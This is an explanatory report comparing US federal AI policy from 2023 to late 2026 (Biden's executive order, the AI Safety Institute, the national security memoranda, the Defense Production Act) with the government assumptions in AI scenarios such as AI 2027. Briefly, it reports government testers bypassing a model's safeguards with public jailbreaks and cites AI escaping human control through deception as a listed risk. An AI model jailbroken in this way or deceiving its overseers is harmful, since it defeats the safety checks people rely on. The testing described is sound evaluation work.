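# US federal AI policy from 2023 to 2026 compared with what AI scenarios assumed

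## How a scenario's picture of the government can be checked

An AI scenario is a dated narrative of how artificial intelligence, and the response to it, might unfold. Some are meant as forecasts and others as plausible paths. Two of the best known are *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, and *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. Both lead up to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at every mental task, and both give the United States government a large role. The record of federal AI policy, from the executive order President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 to early December 2026, is now long enough to compare with what these scenarios assumed.

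Any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive depends on assumptions about what the US government does before then. Mandatory testing delays a model's release, funding for chips and power stations speeds up the next model, and security clearance requirements remove some of the staff. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan to give the leading developer the data centres of trailing companies, which would raise that developer's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. Computing power is the main limit on research at that point in the story, so carrying out the plan would make every later event happen sooner.

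Government choices can change a scenario's timeline by much more than a few months. In the newer scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the United States and China agree to slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, told the legal and national security publication Lawfare in August 2026 that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two countries had carried on as fast as they could.

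### Awareness, passivity and intervention

The claim that the government "will wake up to AI" contains at least three claims, about awareness, passivity and intervention, and each needs its own evidence. Awareness is what federal officials know about the most capable systems and how soon they learn it. Passivity means the government leaves developers' decisions alone, whether from inattention or by choice. Intervention is federal action that changes what a developer does, from reporting requirements to government ownership.

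A government can know about an AI advance without intervening. In *AI 2027*, the leading company shows its new model to defence and security officials in February 2027. A staffer writes the president a memo with options that run from business as usual to full nationalization. The president holds off on major action but adds some security terms to a defence contract. Scoring this scene as "the government wakes up" would miss most of the forecast, which is that the president is informed and mainly waits.

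A government can be active on AI policy without being interventionist towards developers. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that told several federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). The order aimed to lift rules from developers and imposed none on them. Slow procedure can also leave developers without new rules, even if nobody intends it to. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee by 17 September 2026 and none had reached the House floor.

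A government can also intervene in AI before it is well informed about it. Biden's 2023 order required developers of very large models to report on them, and governments impose such requirements because their officials do not yet know enough.

### The federal bodies

The Commerce Department writes the export rules for AI chips. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025, which tests models with their developers' consent. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so its staff can judge how well a model can hack. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, is the largest federal buyer of technology and can put conditions on what it buys. The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates defence,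 intelligence and foreign policy for the president and advises him, but it does not command companies. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and nuclear weapons expertise. Congress writes laws, approves spending and can summon executives to testify. The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027.

### The instruments, in order of force

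| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it comes undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at the White House's request | Nobody in law | A company stops complying |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; companies only where a statute behind the order reaches them | A later president revokes it, a court blocks it or Congress nullifies it |
| National security memorandum | The president | Defence and intelligence agencies | A later president replaces it, perhaps in secret |
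| Agency rule | A department using power that Congress delegated | Everyone in the regulated group, companies included | A new rule, a court ruling or a statute |
| Procurement condition | The agency that is buying | Companies that want the contract | Either side renegotiates or walks away |
| Defense Production Act order | The president, or an official to whom he delegates | Companies able to supply what the government needs | The president withdraws it, or the law behind it expires |
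| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or by a two-thirds vote over his veto | Everyone within its terms, the states included | Another statute, a court ruling or a built-in expiry date |
| Ownership | The executive, with authority and money from Congress | The company, from the inside | The government sells its stake |

The order of the rows is approximate. A procurement condition can hurt a company that depends on defence contracts more than any rule would, but a company with no federal business can ignore it.

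Executive orders are the instrument outsiders most often misjudge. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report for the Congressional Research Service (the research staff of Congress), notes that the Constitution does not address them and that no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. The service's 2014 report, also titled *Executive Orders*, explains that orders and presidential memoranda have the force of law when they rest on proper authority. An order based on a statute that reaches private companies can therefore bind those companies, while one based only on the president's position as head of the executive branch directs only his own officials.

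Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to the December 2025 order on the grounds that "an executive order can't block states". The order instead used financial pressure, telling the Commerce Department to withhold broadband funds from states whose AI laws it found onerous.

The Congressional Research Service finds no general requirement that a president use a particular type of directive for a particular type of action, although a specific statute may require one. The choice between an order and a memorandum still matters to anyone checking a forecast, because a national security memorandum may have classified parts, so outsiders can underestimate what the government knew or ordered.

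Both kinds of directive are easy to reverse. Wilhelm, also of the Congressional Research Service, quotes an adviser to President George W. Bush who said future presidents would have to "repeal or live with" one order. Courts can also act within days, as when a federal judge temporarily blocked Trump's new order on birthright citizenship in January 2025 (Bomboy, 2025, *Defining the president's constitutional powers to issue executive orders*).

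Agency rules reach companies directly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 aimed at Chinese AI developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Rules take longer to make and repeal than orders, but Congress can stop them. In an example from outside AI, the funding law of September 2026 barred the White House budget office from finishing a rule on federal grants until 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

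A statute is harder to pass and to undo. CAISI, for example, now works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would write the institute into law, give it $300 million and let the government fine large developers up to $1 million per violation per day. Even then, the auditing and transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

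Ownership is at the end of the scale because a government that owned a developer would no longer need to give it orders from outside. It is also the instrument whose necessity is most disputed. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, points out that private firms make up much of the supply chain for bombers and submarines, and that the security services already know how to protect their own secrets without enlisting a whole industry. If that is right, a government could control most of what it cares about through contracts, and a forecast of tight federal control could come true without nationalization.

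### The Defense Production Act

When a scenario calls for government compulsion, its authors tend to cite the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain in force, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them.

Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. In practice, officials attach a priority rating and a delivery date to a purchase, most often under regulations called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. The president must consider the step necessary or appropriate for national defence. He must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.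 Title III authorises loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions, a procedure for voluntary agreements between government and industry, and the power to require information from companies. Although it sits among the "general provisions", this last power is important for AI because it can let officials learn what companies are doing without taking control of them.

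Presidents have stretched the Defense Production Act (DPA) a long way. In June 2026 Trump used its section on voluntary agreements to address munitions shortages, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, and in October his administration turned to DPA funding to raise fuel production. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls it a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Given that history, few people would be surprised if a president used the DPA for AI.

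The plan in *AI 2027* to take data centres from some companies and give them to a competitor goes beyond the powers in the Defense Production Act's three current titles, as the Congressional Research Service summarizes them. The original 1950 act also had a title on requisitioning property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Government lawyers would probably have to argue that steering computing capacity towards one company counts as allocation under Title I, and they could expect a court challenge.

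The DPA also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. In November 2025 Congress revived it only until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and by August the expiry date was 30 September. In early September Trump signed a stopgap funding law that extended the authority again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). That law expires on 11 December 2026. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reports that Congress had not yet passed a replacement as of 30 November. If the DPA lapsed, the government would lose the power to compel priority for its orders, though a few sections, including the one on voluntary agreements, would remain in force.

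A pending reform bill would renew the act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. Under the bill, a president would have to publicly declare an emergency before commanding AI companies, which would be politically harder than using the act today.

### Three rules for a fair test

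#### An order signed is not an order carried out

A signed order shows what the government intends, but it takes effect only if an agency meets its deadline, finds the money and survives the lawsuits. By June 2026, six months after Trump signed the order against state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast described the administration's effort as stalled in the courts. The gap between approval and effect is even clearer in chip exports. Records released by a House committee chairman showed that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that none of them had shipped as of that month. Someone checking this policy would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they counted approvals or deliveries.

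A search of signed documents alone would also undercount what the government does, because it would miss CAISI's voluntary testing with developers, which no order requires.

#### A best guess is not a plot device or a warning

*AI 2027* states that its aim was predictive accuracy, and Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Lawfare that each step was their best guess at what would most likely happen next. It is therefore fair to compare the scenario with actual events, though not every part should be judged equally strictly. The second, more hopeful ending was written after the first was finished. The scenario also invents a single leading company, "OpenBrain", and puts its rivals three to nine months behind, partly to avoid singling out a real firm. It is reasonable to check whether federal officials deal with one leader, as in the story, or with several companies at once, but not to fault the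 scenario because OpenBrain doesn't exist.

*AI 2040* has to be treated differently because it assumes that the government takes the authors' advice. Kokotajlo calls it "not a prediction, it's a recommendation". If the government does something else, the authors have failed to persuade it, but they have not made a forecasting error.

*Situational Awareness* is hard to check because its chapter on government, *IV. The Project* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), mixes forecasts with advice. It forecasts that the US government "will be at the helm" and that Congress "will" appropriate trillions for chips and power, then argues in the next lines that the country will *need* government involvement to withstand espionage. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) classes the merger of the labs and the trillions from Congress as "political prescriptions", which is generous to Aschenbrenner. Where an author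 writes "will", it is fairer to treat the sentence as a prediction.

Warnings complicate the check, because officials who heed a warning can prevent what it predicted. Vice President JD Vance has said that he read *AI 2027*. If the government acts earlier than *AI 2027* projected, the scenario itself may be a small part of the reason, but nobody can measure its effect.

#### A missed date can have two causes

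Suppose a scenario has the president briefed on a dangerous model in a given month, and the month passes without a briefing. The government may have been less attentive than the scenario assumed. Or the dangerous model may not exist yet, in which case the assumption about government remains untested. *AI 2027* allows for such a delay, since it says that progress over the course of 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in its story.

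Two comparisons separate these causes. A calendar comparison shows whether the event happened on the scenario's date, and a capability comparison shows whether it happened at the scenario's level of AI capability. If AI progress and the briefing both come a year late, the author was wrong about the technology but right about how the government would respond to it. If the briefing comes on time but concerns a much weaker model, officials acted earlier in AI's development than the author expected.

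Capability comparison is the better test of most claims about government, though it takes judgement. A real model may hack as well as the fictional system but do research much less well. In that case, the capability to compare is the one that gets officials' attention in the story. In the *AI 2027* briefing, that capability is hacking. The model is slightly worse than the best human hackers but can run in thousands of copies. As of early December 2026, the date of that scene is still two months away, so for now only the capability comparison can test it.

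Elections and the expiry dates of laws follow the calendar regardless of AI progress. A new Congress takes office in January 2027 however capable AI is by then. A scenario that depends on a Defense Production Act order in a month when the act has lapsed has a problem, even if it assumes faster AI progress.

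## Reporting rules and safety testing under Biden, October 2023 to January 2025

In the summer of 2023 the federal government had no rules specifically for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised at the White House to test new models for security risks before release, partly with outside experts, and to share what they learned about those risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

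The testing promise covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and others already on the market. Companies chose their own testers, and no official could demand the test results. The signatories meant the promises to last until regulations covered much the same issues.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden made part of this a legal duty on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

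The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and was useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or need only easy changes to do so. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Many people in 2023 still regarded the third example, loss of control over AI, as science fiction.

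Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so a duty to report planned models needs something easier to measure. The order used computing power, counted in elementary arithmetic operations, until Commerce could define better conditions:

- For most models, the threshold was more than 10²⁶ operations in training, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, it was more than 10²³ operations.
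- For a computing cluster, it was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, with the machines in one data centre and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

A developer above the reporting threshold had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from physical attacks and cyberattacks. It had to report who owned and held the model weights and how it secured them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm, and any steps it took in response. The owner of a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

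The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not tested for biological weapons risks had nothing to report on them. Section 4.2 did not give Commerce the power to stop a training run or a release.

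The order based these reports on the Defense Production Act's power to require information from companies. Under separate emergency economic powers, Biden told Commerce to propose rules making US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

### Measuring a training run

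The number of operations in a training run can be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. The usual formula for a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. It then does about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

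Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, makes a good example because Meta published both figures. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is 38% of the general reporting threshold, even though the training run was one of the largest openly documented in 2024. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross the threshold with a model of the same size.

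The cluster threshold was also high. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI training chip at the time, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster needed around 100,000 of them to qualify. Meta used about 16,000. The order did not specify a precision, and at 8 bits the chip is roughly twice as fast, so 50,000 might have been enough. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would complete 10²⁶ operations in eleven and a half days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that speed, so one would take about a month.

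Biden's officials had set these numbers for the next generation of models. But the biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and the largest version of ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, exceeded it by a factor of roughly ten.

The number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to what it can do. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. Some models, such as OpenAI's o1, released in full in December 2024, also improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, which adds nothing to the training total. As these methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models, so the order required Commerce to keep updating it.

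### One survey and an unfinished rule

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The survey went to companies the bureau had identified as developing or planning such models. The bureau described it that September in a Federal Register proposal for a permanent reporting system, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The reporting duty therefore took effect at least once. Outsiders cannot judge how much officials learned from the survey because the law protects the confidentiality of companies' answers.

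Under the permanent system, a company would have reported to the bureau every three months on any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

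To use the Defense Production Act, the bureau had to explain how AI safety related to industrial production. It argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly needed AI models, so the government had to know how many American companies could supply them and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. It said the government also had to know whether enemies could use the models to build weapons, since the defence industry would have to prepare for that. The act allows the government to collect information for studies of the industrial base, and the bureau treated its reports as part of such a study.

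The first part of this argument is ordinary industrial policy. The last part goes further, because the same reasoning would let the government ask about almost any dangerous civilian technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't help its legal case when it announced the proposal, calling the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". The proposal contained no such standards and would only have required companies to report. No court ruled on the argument before the order behind the proposal was revoked.

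Public comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as neither enacted nor finalized, based on a copy from that November. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office, before Commerce had finalized the rule.

### The AI Safety Institute and its first tests

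The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) a day after the executive order came out, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Commerce set up the institute inside NIST under powers the department already had. The institute helped carry out the order's instructions on testing guidance. Although people often assume that the order created the institute, its existence did not depend on the order, which is why it could survive the order's revocation.

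The institute also had no power to compel anyone. Its access to models came from agreements it announced with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, under which the two companies would let it examine major new models before and after release. The institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest ways to make the models safer. It had no such agreement with Google, Meta or xAI at that point.

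The US and British institutes then ran two joint tests. The first covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The testers examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. In most cases, they got answers the model should have refused by using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The institutes published these findings four weeks after the release.

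The institutes published the report on their second test, of o1, in December. o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models they tested. It solved three cryptography problems that none of the others had solved. However, public challenges like these are easier to score than a real attack on a defended network.

The tests showed that a small civilian office could get an unreleased model from a leading company, find a weakness in it and compare it with its predecessors. The company was free to decide what to do about the findings, and a less cooperative developer could have refused to take part.

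### The national security memorandum

On 24 October 2024 Biden gave the institute a more formal position in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, which his executive order had called for. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the nearly 40-page memorandum as by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind up to then.

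NSM-25 made the institute the government's main contact for private AI developers on voluntary testing. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and relay recommendations. It would also lead unclassified testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously.

Two agencies with the relevant expertise and access to secrets would handle the classified work. The National Security Agency (NSA) would test how much a model could help with offensive hacking. The Energy Department, mostly through the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks. Testers must know the real secrets of bomb design to tell whether a model has revealed one, and those secrets shouldn't be kept in an office that deals with companies every day. Agencies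 had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

Biden set deadlines in days from his signature. In calendar terms they were:

| Due | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | NSA | Develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of hacking capabilities |
| 21 February 2025 | Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks |
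| 22 April 2025 | AISI | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, and issue testing guidance to developers |
| 22 April 2025 | Energy Department | Complete first nuclear evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it |
| 22 May 2025 | Energy Department, Homeland Security Department and AISI | Draw up a roadmap for classified chemical and biological testing |
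| 21 July 2025 | AISI and the Energy Department | Report findings to the president |

All of these dates fell after Biden left office. The law firm Alston & Bird had already calculated the April date in its summary for clients, *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. The o1 test arguably counted towards the institute's target of two models, but most of the programme depended on whether the next president wanted it.

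The instructions for the institute's tests also covered whether a model could "automate development and deployment of other models" with dangerous capabilities. The plot of *AI 2027*, which appeared a little over five months after those instructions, depends on a version of this capability, AI that speeds up AI research.

#### Protecting developers from spies

NSM-25 committed the government to protecting American AI developers from foreign intelligence services. National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review whether US intelligence priorities adequately covered threats to the AI industry. Intelligence officials then had another 90 days to list the weak points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways for a foreign state to attack them. The committee that reviews foreign investments would consider whether a deal gave foreigners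 access to training techniques or model weights.

None of this required a developer to improve its own security. The government would look for spies and offer help "as necessary", but companies still decided how to store their model weights and whom to hire.

#### Limits on military use

The memorandum's restrictions on military and intelligence uses of AI applied to government agencies' use of models they had built or bought. The White House published the details the same day in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework banned some uses outright, such as targeting people solely for exercising constitutional rights or removing human control from the steps needed to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

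Other uses counted as "high impact", including AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions that could create significant risks to national security or civil liberties. Agencies had to test and monitor these systems, and train and supervise their human operators. Each agency also had to have a chief AI officer and keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses. Agencies could waive the requirements for high-impact uses when a critical mission needed it.

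### What happened to the memorandum

According to the primary documents, Trump did not repeal both the executive order and the memorandum on his first day, although many accounts imply that he did.

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which Trump signed on 20 January, revoked a long list of Biden's actions, including Executive Order 14110. The list also includes several presidential memoranda, on subjects such as oil leasing and Cuba, but not NSM-25. In a separate section, Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind.

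Three days later, Trump's *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025) required a second review, covering everything the government had done under the revoked AI order. This appears to include NSM-25, since its first paragraph states that it fulfils an instruction in that order. Trump's two orders called for reviews, but neither ended the memorandum.

The Institute for Law & AI had anticipated that the two documents might be treated differently. Writing after the 2024 election, it noted that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day, but that presidents tend to keep more of their predecessors' national security policy than of their other policies. Parts of the memorandum also seemed consistent with Trump's first-term approach.

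NSM-25 remained formally in place, though under review, for more than sixteen months of Trump's term, until the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it in June 2026. Section 3(f) reads, "This memorandum hereby rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance." Most accounts date the signing to 5 June, but Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, gives 6 June. As of early December 2026, NSPM-11 is the current memorandum.

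The memorandum is formally in place, but that is weak evidence that anyone followed it. Its legal status doesn't show, for example, whether the NSA met its February 2025 deadline. Agencies were supposed to report their progress to the president, and the public had no right to see those reports.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum, NSPM-11, accuses NSM-25 of burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and leaving the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The two memoranda have more in common than this suggests. Both promise help against foreign spies, though NSPM-11 is more specific, offering "willing" companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and joint security exercises. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Council on Foreign Relations), Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under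 Biden, finds more continuity than change, especially in holding human commanders responsible for how they use AI.

His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, describes a larger change in who does the testing. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models with the companies' consent. NSPM-11 has the defence and intelligence agencies develop their own testing methods and makes reliability a condition of the contracts they sign. Biden's memorandum was addressed to the Commerce Secretary, among others, but Trump's was not. Commerce's institute, now called CAISI, still tests models, but NSPM-11 gives it no part in the agencies' work.

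NSPM-11 weakens civil liberties protections mainly by making them less detailed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center dismisses its language on constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance, and it orders a new policy on how national security agencies govern their use of AI. Unlike NSM-25, it does not require that policy to list prohibited uses or to be public where feasible.

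### What the government knew and could demand by January 2025

When Biden left office, officials had the answers to one compulsory survey, by then a year old, and the results of two joint tests. They also had whatever companies told them voluntarily and whatever the intelligence agencies had found out, which outsiders can't assess. This was much more than the government had known in mid-2023, but still not much information for tracking a technology whose leading model changed every few months.

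The institute saw models shortly before release, when a developer had already finished most of the work. In *AI 2027*, the most important systems spend months doing research inside the company before the public sees them. Testing tied to release could come too late for such a system, or not happen at all if the company never released it. The quarterly reports on planned training runs required by the unfinished reporting rule would have alerted officials before the system existed, if the run was above the threshold.

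The government did not use its full legal power to collect information. The Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information by regulation or subpoena, inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony, where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the act. Biden's officials used this power for a questionnaire. They did not claim the power to make developers run tests, tighten security or postpone releases, and the memorandum's testing programme was voluntary throughout.

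Some critics thought even this went too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, objected to Biden's use of a Cold War-era defence law as the basis for rules on AI models. Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation. The legal objection has some merit, as the earlier discussion of the bureau's reasoning showed. The complaint about innovation applies better to the rest of the order, which covered hiring, housing, health care and many other areas, than to the reporting duty. The duty stopped no one from training a model, and its general threshold was above the amount of computation Meta needed for its largest one.

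Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, Chaudhry (2024) asked Commerce in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* to expand the quarterly reports so they gave a more accurate picture of companies' safety tests. He also proposed a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of AI chips. Officials had few ways to check what companies told them, and the employee channel would have given them another. The registry would have helped them find unreported clusters.

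Revoking the executive order ended the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress kept the act in force, Trump's Commerce Department could have sent out the same survey again.

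## What the scenarios of 2024 and 2025 assumed about Washington

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after the Commerce Department sent out its only survey of AI developers but before the AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with any of them. *AI 2027* followed in April 2025, less than three months after Trump revoked the executive order behind that survey. In both scenarios, the government becomes far more involved in AI development than it was under Biden's reporting rules and voluntary tests.

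The scenarios differ on when the government gains authority over AI development. Aschenbrenner expects it to take charge before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do most AI research and so produce better AI systems ever faster. In *AI 2027*, the leading company automates its research first, and officials get a vote several months later, when they can only decide whether to let it continue.

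### Aschenbrenner's government project

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will exist by 2027 or 2028. He calls it The Project, and he describes this prediction, his main claim, as "not normative, but descriptive". Elsewhere in the chapter he says the project will be under way by "late 26/27/28", so the forecast spans roughly late 2026 to the end of 2028.

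His dates for the government follow from his dates for the technology. By 2025 or 2026, he expects AI to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and to earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington becomes sombre, and people in the Pentagon and in closed congressional briefings start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents trained on computing clusters that cost over $100 billion begin to automate software engineering and other office work. He expects the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

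Leopold Aschenbrenner expected officials to be slow until the mood changed. He called their engagement with AI in 2024 impressive for such an early stage, but thought almost nobody understood how far the technology would go. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his estimate that "perhaps a few hundred people in the world" did.

Three things change officials' minds in his account. Leading scientists and executives gradually agree that AGI is close. AI systems show frightening capabilities, perhaps by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by hacking critical systems on their own. And somebody discovers that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs, which he thinks is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger.

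According to Axios, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. This espionage forecast has one of the most precise dates in the series, but it is among the hardest to check because successful spies keep their thefts secret and victims may never notice.

#### What The Project would look like

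Aschenbrenner thinks the AI labs might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud computing companies, so the Project would not have to be a nationalised company. The labs would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), which he compares to the promises they made at the White House in 2023. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. Congress would have to approve the money, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials.

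This leaves room for much disagreement about what would fulfil the forecast. An ordinary defence contract with one lab would clearly not be enough, since Aschenbrenner also describes a merger, a secure site and trillions of dollars. A sensible minimum is that federal officials have the final say over whether the leading developers train their most advanced systems.

#### Why he thinks it has to happen

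Aschenbrenner's main argument for a government project is security, which he thinks is, in some sense, enough on its own to make one necessary. He doubts that any private company could protect its model weights if stealing them became the top priority of China's intelligence service. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, limits on their freedom to leave, and work inside a SCIF, a facility for handling classified information. The government would also have to guard the data centres.

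Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage and that China is still in the race, according to chapter summaries published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). He believes a lead of a few months could decide a war. He therefore wants the United States to pool its researchers and chips, and then to stop hostile states and terrorists from building their own superintelligence.

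He also argues that no chief executive should command what would, at least at first, be the most powerful weapon in the world. Competition also creates a safety problem. A company that finds a warning sign in its newest system may want to delay the next training run by three months, but its rivals would carry on. He thinks regulation wouldn't solve this, because during an intelligence explosion the situation would change every week, while regulators would spend years on careful evaluations and safety standards.

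These arguments give reasons for a government to want control, but they do not show that it would act before the intelligence explosion. For that claim, Aschenbrenner relies on two historical analogies.

The first is Covid. In late February 2020 he could see infections growing exponentially, while New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. He expects the response to AI to be just as late, crude and large.

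The second is the Manhattan Project. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Franklin Roosevelt a letter about atomic bombs, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard. Roosevelt's officials formed a committee, and Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, about $135,000 today. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full effort began only in December 1941.

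The Covid response is good evidence that Washington can spend trillions of dollars at short notice, but much weaker evidence that it would take over AI. In 2020 the government ordered vaccines in advance from private firms without nationalizing those firms. Everyone could also see hospitals filling up, whereas officials may see no comparable sign of an AI emergency, because a company can keep its most capable model to itself for months.

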